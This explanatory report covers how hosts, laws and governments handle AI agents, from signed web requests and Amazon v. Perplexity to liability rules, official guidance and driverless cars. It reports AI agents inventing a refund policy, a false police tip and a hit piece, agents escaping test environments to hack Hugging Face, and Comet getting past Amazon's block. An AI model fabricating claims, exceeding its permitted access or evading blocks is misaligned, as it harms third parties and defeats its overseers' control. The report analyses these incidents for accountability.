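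## Rules and identity checks set by hosts

A host's guardrail is a condition that the host sets for any agent entering its space, whatever the agent's operator allows. A library, for example, could limit automated visitors to one message a day to protect its staff. But such a rule works only if the library can tell which visitors are agents.

### Four questions about a visitor

Discussions of AI identity often run four notions together.

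| Notion | Question | What the library could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Is this an AI? | Send a standard reply instead of spending a morning on the email |
| Identification | Which agent is it? | Report a fault to the developer, or block that one product |
| Traceability | Whose agent is it? | Ask the reader to stop it, or suspend her card |
| Admission | May it act here? | Answer its questions but refuse its bookings |

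A host can have any one of these without the others. If the woman's agent books a room with her library card, the booking identifies her but doesn't show that software made it. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, had a website that described it as an OpenClaw agent, but nobody could find its operator.

### A week on Reddit and an email from "Sam"

In October 2020 a Reddit account called thegentlemetre answered questions on AskReddit, a forum with about 30 million members, for about a week before anyone exposed it as a bot. It used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that summer. Many of its answers were harmless anecdotes, but some discussed suicide. The programmer Philip Winston grew suspicious because the account posted long answers about once a minute. He matched their style to Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3. The app's developer then blocked the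 bot, which stopped posting within the hour.

Identifying the tool was enough, even if nobody knew who ran the account, because one developer controlled access to the tool. That remedy is less dependable now that people can run capable models on their own computers. A limit on how often new accounts may post would have slowed the bot even if nobody had recognised it.

In April 2025, customers of the coding tool Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one customer asked support why, an AI system replied in an email signed "Sam" that a subscription covered only one device. The system had made up this rule, and some customers announced that they were cancelling before the company corrected the error. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and said that the company would label AI replies to support emails.

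Here the customer knew which company had sent the message, which made the false policy believable. The message was not labeled as coming from an AI agent. A label would have given the customer a reason to doubt the answer but no way to check it, so a company that labels such emails should also let customers reach a person. In Wang and colleagues' terms, a label makes the agent's role clear but does little about unclear provenance.

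### Open-source projects

Volunteers review changes to matplotlib, which people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), wrote that coding agents had caused a surge in low-quality contributions that strained the volunteers. The project therefore required new code to have a human in the loop "who can demonstrate understanding of the changes".

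Requiring contributors to understand their changes moves work back to them. An agent can write a change in minutes that takes a volunteer an hour to check, and someone who has to understand each change before submitting it will probably submit fewer. But if the contributor's agent also answers the reviewer's questions, the reviewer learns little about what the contributor understands. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, another scientific software project, tells contributors not to use AI to communicate with reviewers, though its stated reason is that AI is too wordy.

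Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now lists agents "directly interacting with the project" among unacceptable uses of AI, which covers opening proposals and posting comments. People may still use AI to understand the code, get ideas or translate their comments. The form for new proposals includes a question about whether and how the contributor used AI. Under the guide, maintainers will close AI-generated proposals for starter tasks and may ban people who harm the project by using AI irresponsibly.

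Starter tasks are meant for newcomers, so even good code from an agent would defeat their purpose. This justifies the rule on starter tasks despite MJ Rathbun's demand that maintainers judge the code and not the coder. silx forbids AI on its easy tasks for the same reason.

Other projects draw the line in similar places:

- The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, from an organisation that teaches computing skills, bars contributions by agents as a security risk that removes human review. It exempts the organisation's own non-agentic automation.
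- SunPy's *AI Usage*, from a solar physics project, asks people not to submit fully automated proposals but accepts responsible AI assistance, provided that it doesn't shift disproportionate effort onto the project.
- WordPress' *AI Guidelines* ask contributors to name the tools they used and what for, and state that "disclosure is not a negative signal".

WordPress' reassurance matters because these rules depend heavily on contributors' honesty. Contributors who expect maintainers to reject AI work have a reason to hide it, so a strict rule may reduce admissions without reducing AI contributions. Matplotlib takes that risk on its starter tasks. Shambaugh could easily apply the rule to MJ Rathbun because the agent's own website identified it as an AI.

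In February 2026 developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, opened a vote on copying matplotlib's policy. The rules' popularity among maintainers is some evidence that the problem is common, but not that the rules solve it. None of these projects seems to have published how many agent contributions it received before and after its rule, or how many it failed to recognise. In the one well-documented case, the rule kept the agent's code out of matplotlib but could not stop the agent from using its own blog to publish an attack.

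### Wikipedia's approvals and social media labels

English Wikipedia had a procedure for approving bots long before today's agents. A prospective operator must describe the bot's task to a group of volunteers, who usually require a limited trial before approving it. The bot edits from its own account, its operator is responsible for its edits, and administrators can block it if it malfunctions. The account covers all four notions, because it shows that software is at work, which bot it is, who runs it and what it may do.

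Wikipedia's bot policy covers automated editing of any kind, so an AI agent that edits on its own needs approval. ClueBot NG, which uses machine learning to find and undo vandalism, has edited with approval for well over a decade. However, the approval procedure suits a bot with one describable task better than a general-purpose agent that chooses its next step as it goes. Since August 2025, administrators have also been able to delete an article without the usual discussion, even if nobody knows who or what wrote it, when it has clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references to works that don't exist.

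Social platforms mostly rely on labels. Since 2022, the platform now called X has let the owner of an automated account add a label that identifies the account as automated and links to the account of the person running it. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, also lets owners mark an account as automated. Owners choose whether to use these labels, so an account without one may still be automated. TikTok and Meta label AI-generated pictures and videos, but these labels don't show whether a person or an agent posted the content.

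### How a website recognises a signed request

Software that visits a website usually identifies itself in a line of text called the user-agent string, but it can put any text there. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical analysis by a former employee of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, explains that browsers have long given false names. Websites used to give worse pages to browsers they didn't recognise, so Chrome's string also mentions Mozilla and Safari, and the smaller browser Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's string unchanged.

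Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces this claim with a digital signature. Suppose the woman's agent runs on its developer's servers and wants to open the library's booking page:

1. In advance, the developer creates two linked digital keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests. It publishes the public key, which lets anyone check those signatures, at a standard address on its own website.
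2. When the model requests the page, the harness signs a short description of the request that includes the library's web address, the current time and an expiry time. It sends the signature with the request and states where to find the public key.
3. The library's server, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature against it.
4. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the server knows which developer's agent is visiting. It then applies whatever rule the library has set for that agent.

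A thief who copied the signature could not use it at another website, because it covers the library's address, and it would soon expire.

The signature proves only that someone with the developer's private key sent the request. It does not prove who the woman is, whether she asked for this booking, or whether a prompt injection has misled her agent. It also does not prove that the developer is trustworthy, since anyone can set up a website, publish a key and start signing. The library still has to decide which developers to admit. To trace a request to a person, it needs the developer's records or its own, such as her library card number.

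Signing is harder for an agent that runs inside a browser on the user's computer. If every copy of the browser contained the private key, somebody could extract it and sign anything. The browser could instead ask the developer's server for each signature, but the developer might then learn which websites the user visits.

OpenAI began signing ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. That year, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business began offering websites ways to check such signatures. Visa used the same method in a scheme for shopping agents, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, set up a group to work on it. Large companies have built the main parts, but there seems to be no published count for 2026 of how many websites check signatures or how much agent traffic carries them. The products in Amazon's disputes show that even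 prominent agents may not identify themselves.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop from inside a customer's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer Kaba claims that Amazon blocked Comet anyway in August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. Amazon sued in November.

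Amazon argues that its store runs on its own computers, that its customers have agreed to its conditions of use, and that those conditions require agents to identify themselves. It concludes that a customer can share her own access with an agent but cannot waive Amazon's conditions. Kaba adds that Comet exposes customers to prompt injection and may serve them badly, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

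Perplexity argues that Comet may go wherever the customer may, because the account is hers and Comet is the software she chose to carry out her instructions. It also questions Amazon's motive, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in the store, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

Both sides are partly right about the technology. Amazon's lawyer told the appeals court that the assistant stops working if it loses its connection to Perplexity, so the customer cannot be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's computer, and that Amazon would hardly be happier with that. But the analysis concedes that a request from the customer's computer doesn't prove that she directed it, because a developer could send its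 own commands through her browser.

In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, barred Perplexity's Comet from Amazon's store while the case continued. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

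On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order altogether, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking, applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and that the customers themselves accessed Amazon, through their own computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken this law. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

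The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" and to the facts before it, so the ruling doesn't establish that an agent may go wherever its user may. The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate customers through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon might now pursue the customers. Different technical facts could also change the answer, because the ruling depends on the customers' computers making the requests.

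In September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's next attempt to restore the ban, and Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that in this complaint Amazon relies on contract law more than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, the trial judge dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon to try to prove its claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

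Amazon has kept blocking agents itself. On 20 September it began showing a warning to people who had sent Muse, Meta's new assistant, to shop in its store. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, which, according to Amazon, doesn't identify itself while browsing. Constantin reports that an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", as delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon's own shopping trial didn't meet that standard, because it listed independent retailers' products without their knowledge.

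Perplexity's argument is weakest where many agents compete for something scarce. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. The library has the same problem if forty agents try to book the study room the moment it becomes free. Amazon has good reason to want to know which agents enter customers' accounts, but requiring agents to identify themselves also makes it easy to exclude those that skip its advertisements. Educated Guesswork warns that if terms of use can dictate a visitor's software, a website could also forbid ad blockers and sue the makers of browsers that include them.

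### What identity rules cost

Honest visitors give up little privacy by disclosing that an agent wrote an email, since the email doesn't have to name anyone. They give up more if the host wants to know whose agent is visiting. The host then has to collect names or rely on a developer that does, and either can leak the names or have to hand them over to a court. A police website that demanded proof of identity to keep out invented tips would also lose some true ones, because a witness to a murder may send a tip only if she can do so anonymously.

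Researchers and journalists often use automated tools to collect information, sometimes about the company whose website they are reading. If that company can make every automated visitor identify itself, it can also turn away its critics. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed together. The brief argues that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage public-interest research and journalism of this kind.

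A technique called Privacy Pass partly resolves the conflict. A company that already trusts a visitor issues her digital tokens, and she gives one to each website. The token proves that she has been vouched for but doesn't reveal who she is. The library could use such tokens to limit how many requests a visitor makes, but if her agent sent forty abusive emails, the library could not use the token to identify her.

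Amazon can employ people to track agents, but a small website, such as one run by a town library or a volunteer project, will probably buy the service from a security company or go without. If most hosts buy from the same few suppliers, those suppliers largely decide which agents can use the web, and they may block a hobbyist's agent that isn't on any of their lists. Automatic checks also sometimes mistake people for bots, especially people who use unusual browsers or assistive software.

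Hosts can limit the burden of these checks by asking for proof only where an agent could use up something that other people need. The library could let anyone read its opening hours, ask for automated emails to be labelled, and require a library card for bookings, as it already does. If it also limited each card to one booking a day, the rule would apply equally to readers and their agents, so the library would not have to tell them apart.

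## Who is responsible, and what governments ask for

If every guardrail fails and an agent harms a stranger, the law determines who must pay for the damage or change how they work. That may not be the person who caused the harm or the one who could most easily have prevented it. Someone causes a harm if it would not have happened without their action, and could have prevented it if a step within their power would have stopped it. They are liable only if a law holds them responsible, which usually depends on what they owed the injured person and how carefully they behaved.

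### A false claim about a librarian

Suppose a bookshop owner uses an agent to write about local events on a town forum, and it falsely claims that a librarian, whom it names, lost her job for stealing. The shop owner is the operator, and the company that runs the forum is the host. Before releasing the agent, its developer had paid a testing company to check whether it makes up claims about people.

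| Party | Did it cause the claim? | Could it have prevented the claim? | Is it liable to the librarian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, by setting the agent running with access to the forum | Yes, by reading the post first | Quite possibly, if it was careless to let the agent post unread |
| Developer | Partly, because its model made the claim up | Partly, through better training or by holding back posts that name people | Possibly, if it knew of the fault and released the agent without reasonable safeguards |
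| Testing company | Only indirectly, if it missed the fault | Perhaps, by reporting the fault before release | Probably not, unless a court finds that it owed her a duty of care |
| Host | It displayed the claim but did not write it | Yes, by checking posts before they appear | Rarely, because US federal law shields websites from most claims over what others post |

The last column is only a rough guide to US law, which courts have barely begun to apply to agents. It also assumes the librarian is a private person, who generally has to prove only carelessness. A senator would have to prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, which is much harder when no person read the claim before it went out.

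The forum could delete the post in seconds, but the law rarely makes it pay. The testing company would be in a worse position if it had promised a closed test environment but left it connected to the live forum, because its mistake would then have let the post out. Mondaq points out that the model, the agent software, the cloud service and the customer's own code may all come from different organisations, so finding who was at fault can take a detailed investigation. The librarian would have to start that investigation without access to anyone's records.

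### "Nobody intended it"

AI systems are not legal persons, and crimes commonly require knowledge or intent, as Live Science explains. A defendant can try to turn this into a general excuse by arguing that nobody is liable, because nobody at the bookshop or the developer knew of the claim or wanted it, and the law cannot punish the software that produced it.

The excuse may work for some crimes. Pennsylvania's law on false reports, for example, applies to a person who pretends to give the police information about an offence while knowing they have none. When a Claude model sent its made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, no employee of Anthropic knew about it, and the model is not a person. A prosecutor would have to find somebody who had the required knowledge when the tip was sent, and there may have been no one.

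Hacking laws raise a similar problem. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that companies could still be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its offences covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They think a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a highly capable hacking agent with internet access and its safeguards off. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

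They draw support from the 1991 case of Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction. But Morris had released his program onto other people's computers on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system. An executive order from June directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases of illegal access by AI, but it does not change what a prosecutor has to prove.

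The excuse is much weaker in civil cases, where the injured person usually doesn't have to prove intent. Three areas of law provide arguments against it.

In law, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The librarian would have to show that the shop owner owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her a loss. If the agent had made up stories before and the owner still let it post about named people without reading the posts first, the fact that she had never seen this particular claim would not help the owner.

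Under US product liability law, the seller of a defective product may have to pay damages even if the seller was careful. But this law mainly covers injuries and property damage, and it is disputed whether software, or the text it produces, counts as a product. It is therefore better suited to cases where a machine injures someone than to cases where a post ruins someone's reputation.

In the law of agency, an "agent" is a person who acts for somebody else. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even wrongs the employer had forbidden. This law does not directly fit AI agents, since they are not persons, but that hardly helps a defendant, because if the software is only a tool, whoever was using it is responsible for its acts. Air Canada argued the opposite after its chatbot wrongly promised a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement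 discount after his flight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars.

Moffatt was a customer who had relied on the airline's own website. The librarian has no such relationship with the shop owner or the developer, and calling the agent a tool does not settle which of those two was using it. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated the shopping assistant as the customers' tool, which helped Perplexity. The question is easier for the 2026 test incidents, because the developer itself often started the agent. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes an advocacy group's claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct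 of its agents". *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, began as a bill called AB 316 and has applied since January 2026. It clearly covers the shop owner and the developer in the librarian's case. It probably also covers the testing company, since testing an agent means using it, but probably not a forum that only displayed the post.

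*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, who introduced the bill, calling it a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is powerful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the defence that the law forbids, and injured people still have to prove every part of their case. The law also doesn't affect criminal charges, such as those for false reports.

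Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text meets this objection by expressly allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The shop owner could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but she could argue that nobody would have expected a tool for event listings to accuse a librarian of theft, or that the developer had kept quiet about a known fault. The developer could reply that she should have read the post. Both might be partly right, and the librarian would have to pursue two defendants who blame each other.

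Whether a developer could have foreseen an agent's action is therefore likely to matter more than how autonomously the agent acted. Each published incident also makes it harder for developers to deny that they could have foreseen a similar one. After the Philadelphia tip, a developer would struggle to claim surprise that an agent had sent a made-up statement through a public form.

### What official guidance asks for

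Lawsuits come after the harm, and governments have mostly relied on advice to tell organisations what to do beforehand. The ten practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 deal with control incidents, in which an agent itself breaks its operator's limits. In May, agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK had jointly issued more general security advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The third document is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The government launched it in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

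| | US practices | Five-country guidance | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Organisations that train and test highly capable agents | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Organisations that deploy agents |
| Permissions | Only the access a task needs, with network traffic limited to a strict list of addresses | The least access possible, with credentials that expire when the job ends | Limited access to tools and outside systems, and an identity that makes the agent traceable |
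| Approval | Senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts | A person approves high-impact actions, and the agent does not decide which ones those are | A person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Limits and stopping | Automatic shutdown of affected runs, and a pause for similar agents | Rate limits that interrupt long tasks, and agents that stop and ask when unsure | Boundaries on what the agent can do, and a gradual rollout |
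| Records and reporting | Notice to those whose systems an agent compromised, and reports to government | Logs that agents cannot write to, and rehearsed plans for incidents | Logging and continuous monitoring |

All three documents are voluntary. The five-country guidance is the most cautious, since it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Taken literally, this would exclude many agents that companies already sell, including those that work inside a person's logged-in accounts. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners were mainly concerned with the security of the organisation that runs the agent. A forum post looks low-risk and non-sensitive to the bookshop because a mistake would expose none of the shop's data, even though the risk falls on the librarian.

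Singapore's framework does the most to address people who approve requests without reading them. IMDA recommends regularly auditing whether human oversight still works, including how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. An organisation could use these figures to spot an employee who approves every request within a second, but not to tell whether a slower employee understood what she approved.

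The US practices give the most detail on what to do after an incident. According to National Law Review, developers should rebuild the agent's environment from verified copies and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should also assume from the start that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup, such as the open internet connections in the 2026 tests.

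Voluntary advice can still matter in court. National Law Review expects the US practices to become a benchmark for what counts as reasonable, even though the agencies say the practices are not legal guidance. The librarian's lawyer could ask why an agent posted accusations that nobody had read when five governments had advised human approval for high-impact actions. That argument would be stronger against a large company than against a shopkeeper who had never heard of the guidance. In Singapore, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the country's framework, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

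The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a binding duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that posts about local events would not normally count as high-risk, so the duty would not help the librarian even after it takes effect.

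### Reports to government and notice to those harmed

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange of safety lessons among developers, researchers, governments and others, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated public authority. The US practices involve both. They remind companies to meet existing legal reporting duties, such as those for cybersecurity incidents, and invite them to tell NIST and the National Security Agency more about what the agent did and why. The Vanguard USA adds that companies should give the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

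A report to government or an exchange among experts may not reach the person harmed. Under the practices, developers should therefore also notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. This would have covered Services Australia. It less clearly covers people harmed without a break-in. Nobody compromised a computer to post the claim about the librarian, and the Philadelphia police received their false tip through a form anyone could use.

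### The objection that the practices are for laboratories

The co-founder of Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, objects that the US agencies addressed the wrong people. Only a handful of laboratories build these agents, while tens of thousands of businesses use them, and the recent incidents affected organisations that were not running the agents. He also notes that the practices include monitoring the model, the harness, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act in somebody else's systems. He wants organisations to include a right to be notified in their contracts with suppliers.

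Advice to laboratories may protect outsiders better than advice to the outsiders themselves, because laboratories can stop an escaping agent at its source, while a victim can only limit the damage. The agencies also state that the practices may apply to organisations that deploy such agents. But this advice doesn't help someone who has already been harmed and needs to know whom to contact, what evidence to keep and what to ask for.

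NIST's planned update of its general incident guidance may fill some of that gap, if it also covers harm from malfunctions. NIST also plans to set up a group of outside experts to inform later publications, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May wanted stronger contract terms on notification and suppliers' duties. Better contracts would help a company that buys an agent, but not the librarian, who has no contract with anybody involved.

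### Lawsuits and investigations

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on California's anti-hacking law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order changes to how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

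Hugging Face is not a party to the case. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident. The Pulse of NH describes this work as educating regulators and the public. If the court finds that this is not enough to give LASST the right to sue, the case could end before the court rules on who is responsible for an agent's actions.

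Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He has asked for a temporary order that would stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Many of his other requests concern ChatGPT and children, so the agent incidents are only part of his case.

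The complaint with the most defendants is Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November. The group, Public Citizen and two other organisations accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair business practices. Their examples include the false tip in Philadelphia and the Medicare breach.

No court seems to have ruled yet on the merits of these claims. All three cases mainly seek orders about future conduct, and none was brought by an organisation whose systems an agent entered. Even if the plaintiffs win, the rulings may not settle who has to compensate a stranger harmed by an agent. An Australian parliamentary inquiry is looking into the Medicare breach, according to Live Science. It can question the company and recommend new laws but cannot decide a claim for damages.

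### Whether guidance or liability has changed conduct

The California Senate Judiciary Committee argues that the risk of liability gives companies a financial reason to test and monitor their systems. That is plausible, but the committee offers no data. No published study seems to compare how companies set up their agents before and after AB 316 or any of the official guidance.

AI companies changed their practices in 2026, but the timing suggests they were reacting to incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted live web access in some of their own tests before the US practices appeared on 16 October. OpenAI answered LASST's lawsuit by pointing to its published technical report, its slower development and the model it had held back. All three came before the suit, so the suit cannot have caused them, though OpenAI may well have expected to be sued. The five-country guidance had recommended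 isolation and minimal access two months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, so a lack of advice alone does not explain the breakout.

Liability could also make companies less open. National Law Review advises them to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction, which can keep the findings out of court. This is hard to reconcile with the request to share timelines and transcripts with the people affected. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a guardrail, who approved it and which containment measures they relied on. Keeping this record might help somebody notice an open internet connection, but it could also become a form that employees sign without checking anything.

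Researchers could measure the effect of the US practices by comparing how quickly developers notify the people affected. If the practices work, the delays for incidents discovered after 16 October should be shorter than the nine days in the Philadelphia case and the 29 or more in the Medicare case. Researchers would need the discovery and notification dates for every incident, including those that companies have not yet disclosed.

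## Vehicles and delivery robots on public streets

Most official guidance for AI agents is voluntary, but governments have set binding rules for agents that drive. A driverless taxi receives a destination, chooses its own manoeuvres and shares the road with people who never agreed to deal with it. The company that runs it is the operator, the city is the host, and pedestrians and other drivers are third parties.

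### Where a driverless car may go

A driverless vehicle's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it may drive itself. A Level 4 vehicle, the most automated kind in use, needs no human driver within its domain, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain in *Rise of the machines*. Until the end of 2024, for example, Waymo's driverless cars used ordinary streets but not motorways.

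A vehicle's operational design domain sets where and under what conditions it may drive itself. If a passenger asks to go outside the mapped area, the software can refuse the trip, just as an allowlist blocks an unlisted website.

The likeness does not hold for conditions that no map can show. An email service can look up whether an agent's token is valid, but a car has to judge from its sensors whether the fog has become too thick. If the sensor data is misleading, the car may drive on with no sign of trouble. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of a company in the field, calls this a silent failure. A change in the weather can also put a car outside its domain, and the car then has to get out of traffic safely, whereas an agent whose token expires can simply stop.

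### Permits, stages and recalls

In the United States, states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) deals with defects. In California, the controls work like this:

1. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. A company needs further permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.
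2. The company expands in stages. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues.
3. The company reports crashes to the state and, since 2021, to NHTSA.
4. If reports suggest a defect, NHTSA investigates and the company may recall the vehicles. NHTSA can later open a "recall query" to check whether the remedy worked.

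The state can also withdraw a permit. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business. Suspending a permit stops a whole fleet at once, but no authority can do the same to an open-source agent running on thousands of private computers.

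Great Britain has a national system under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government authorises vehicles to drive themselves and holds a named company responsible for how they drive. The vehicles must meet the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than that of the average driver. The government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

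### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. In one Austin case, a student was still in the road, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

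Waymo had given its cars two sensible rules that conflicted, to wait for school buses and not to hold up buses or other priority vehicles. A car waiting behind a school bus could conclude that it was in the way and, in the words of the recall documents, "that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, which quotes the documents, reports that the fault affected software released from 20 August 2025. The fault therefore arrived in an update to cars that already had permission to operate.

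Waymo finished replacing the software on 17 November and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. No car had to go to a garage, which is an advantage over recalls of mechanical parts. But because the cars all run the same software, a faulty release puts the same mistake in every car.

By late January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 23 violations, some of them after the recall, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed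 for part of that time. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is concealed in NHTSA's public filing, so outsiders cannot tell how far they have fallen.

The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law. This would have narrowed the operating domain by place and hour, and protected the children whether or not the new software worked. Waymo refused, saying it was confident that its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers do, and that they met thousands of buses a week without trouble. The company may be right, but the district could not check the claim without violation rates for both Waymo and human drivers.

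Waymo says none of the Austin incidents involved a collision, so mandatory crash reports would not have revealed them. The evidence came from bystanders' video and cameras the district had mounted on its buses.

### The San Francisco power cut

When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about what to do, it can request help from staff at another location. This remote assistance differs from an approval checkpoint, which holds every action of a certain kind until a person approves it. The car may never request help if its software is confident but wrong, and when it does request help, it has to wait in the road for a response.

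If the car cannot continue, it makes a minimal-risk stop, a form of safe stopping in which it comes to rest where it is least likely to cause a crash. The stopped car still takes up space that other people need.

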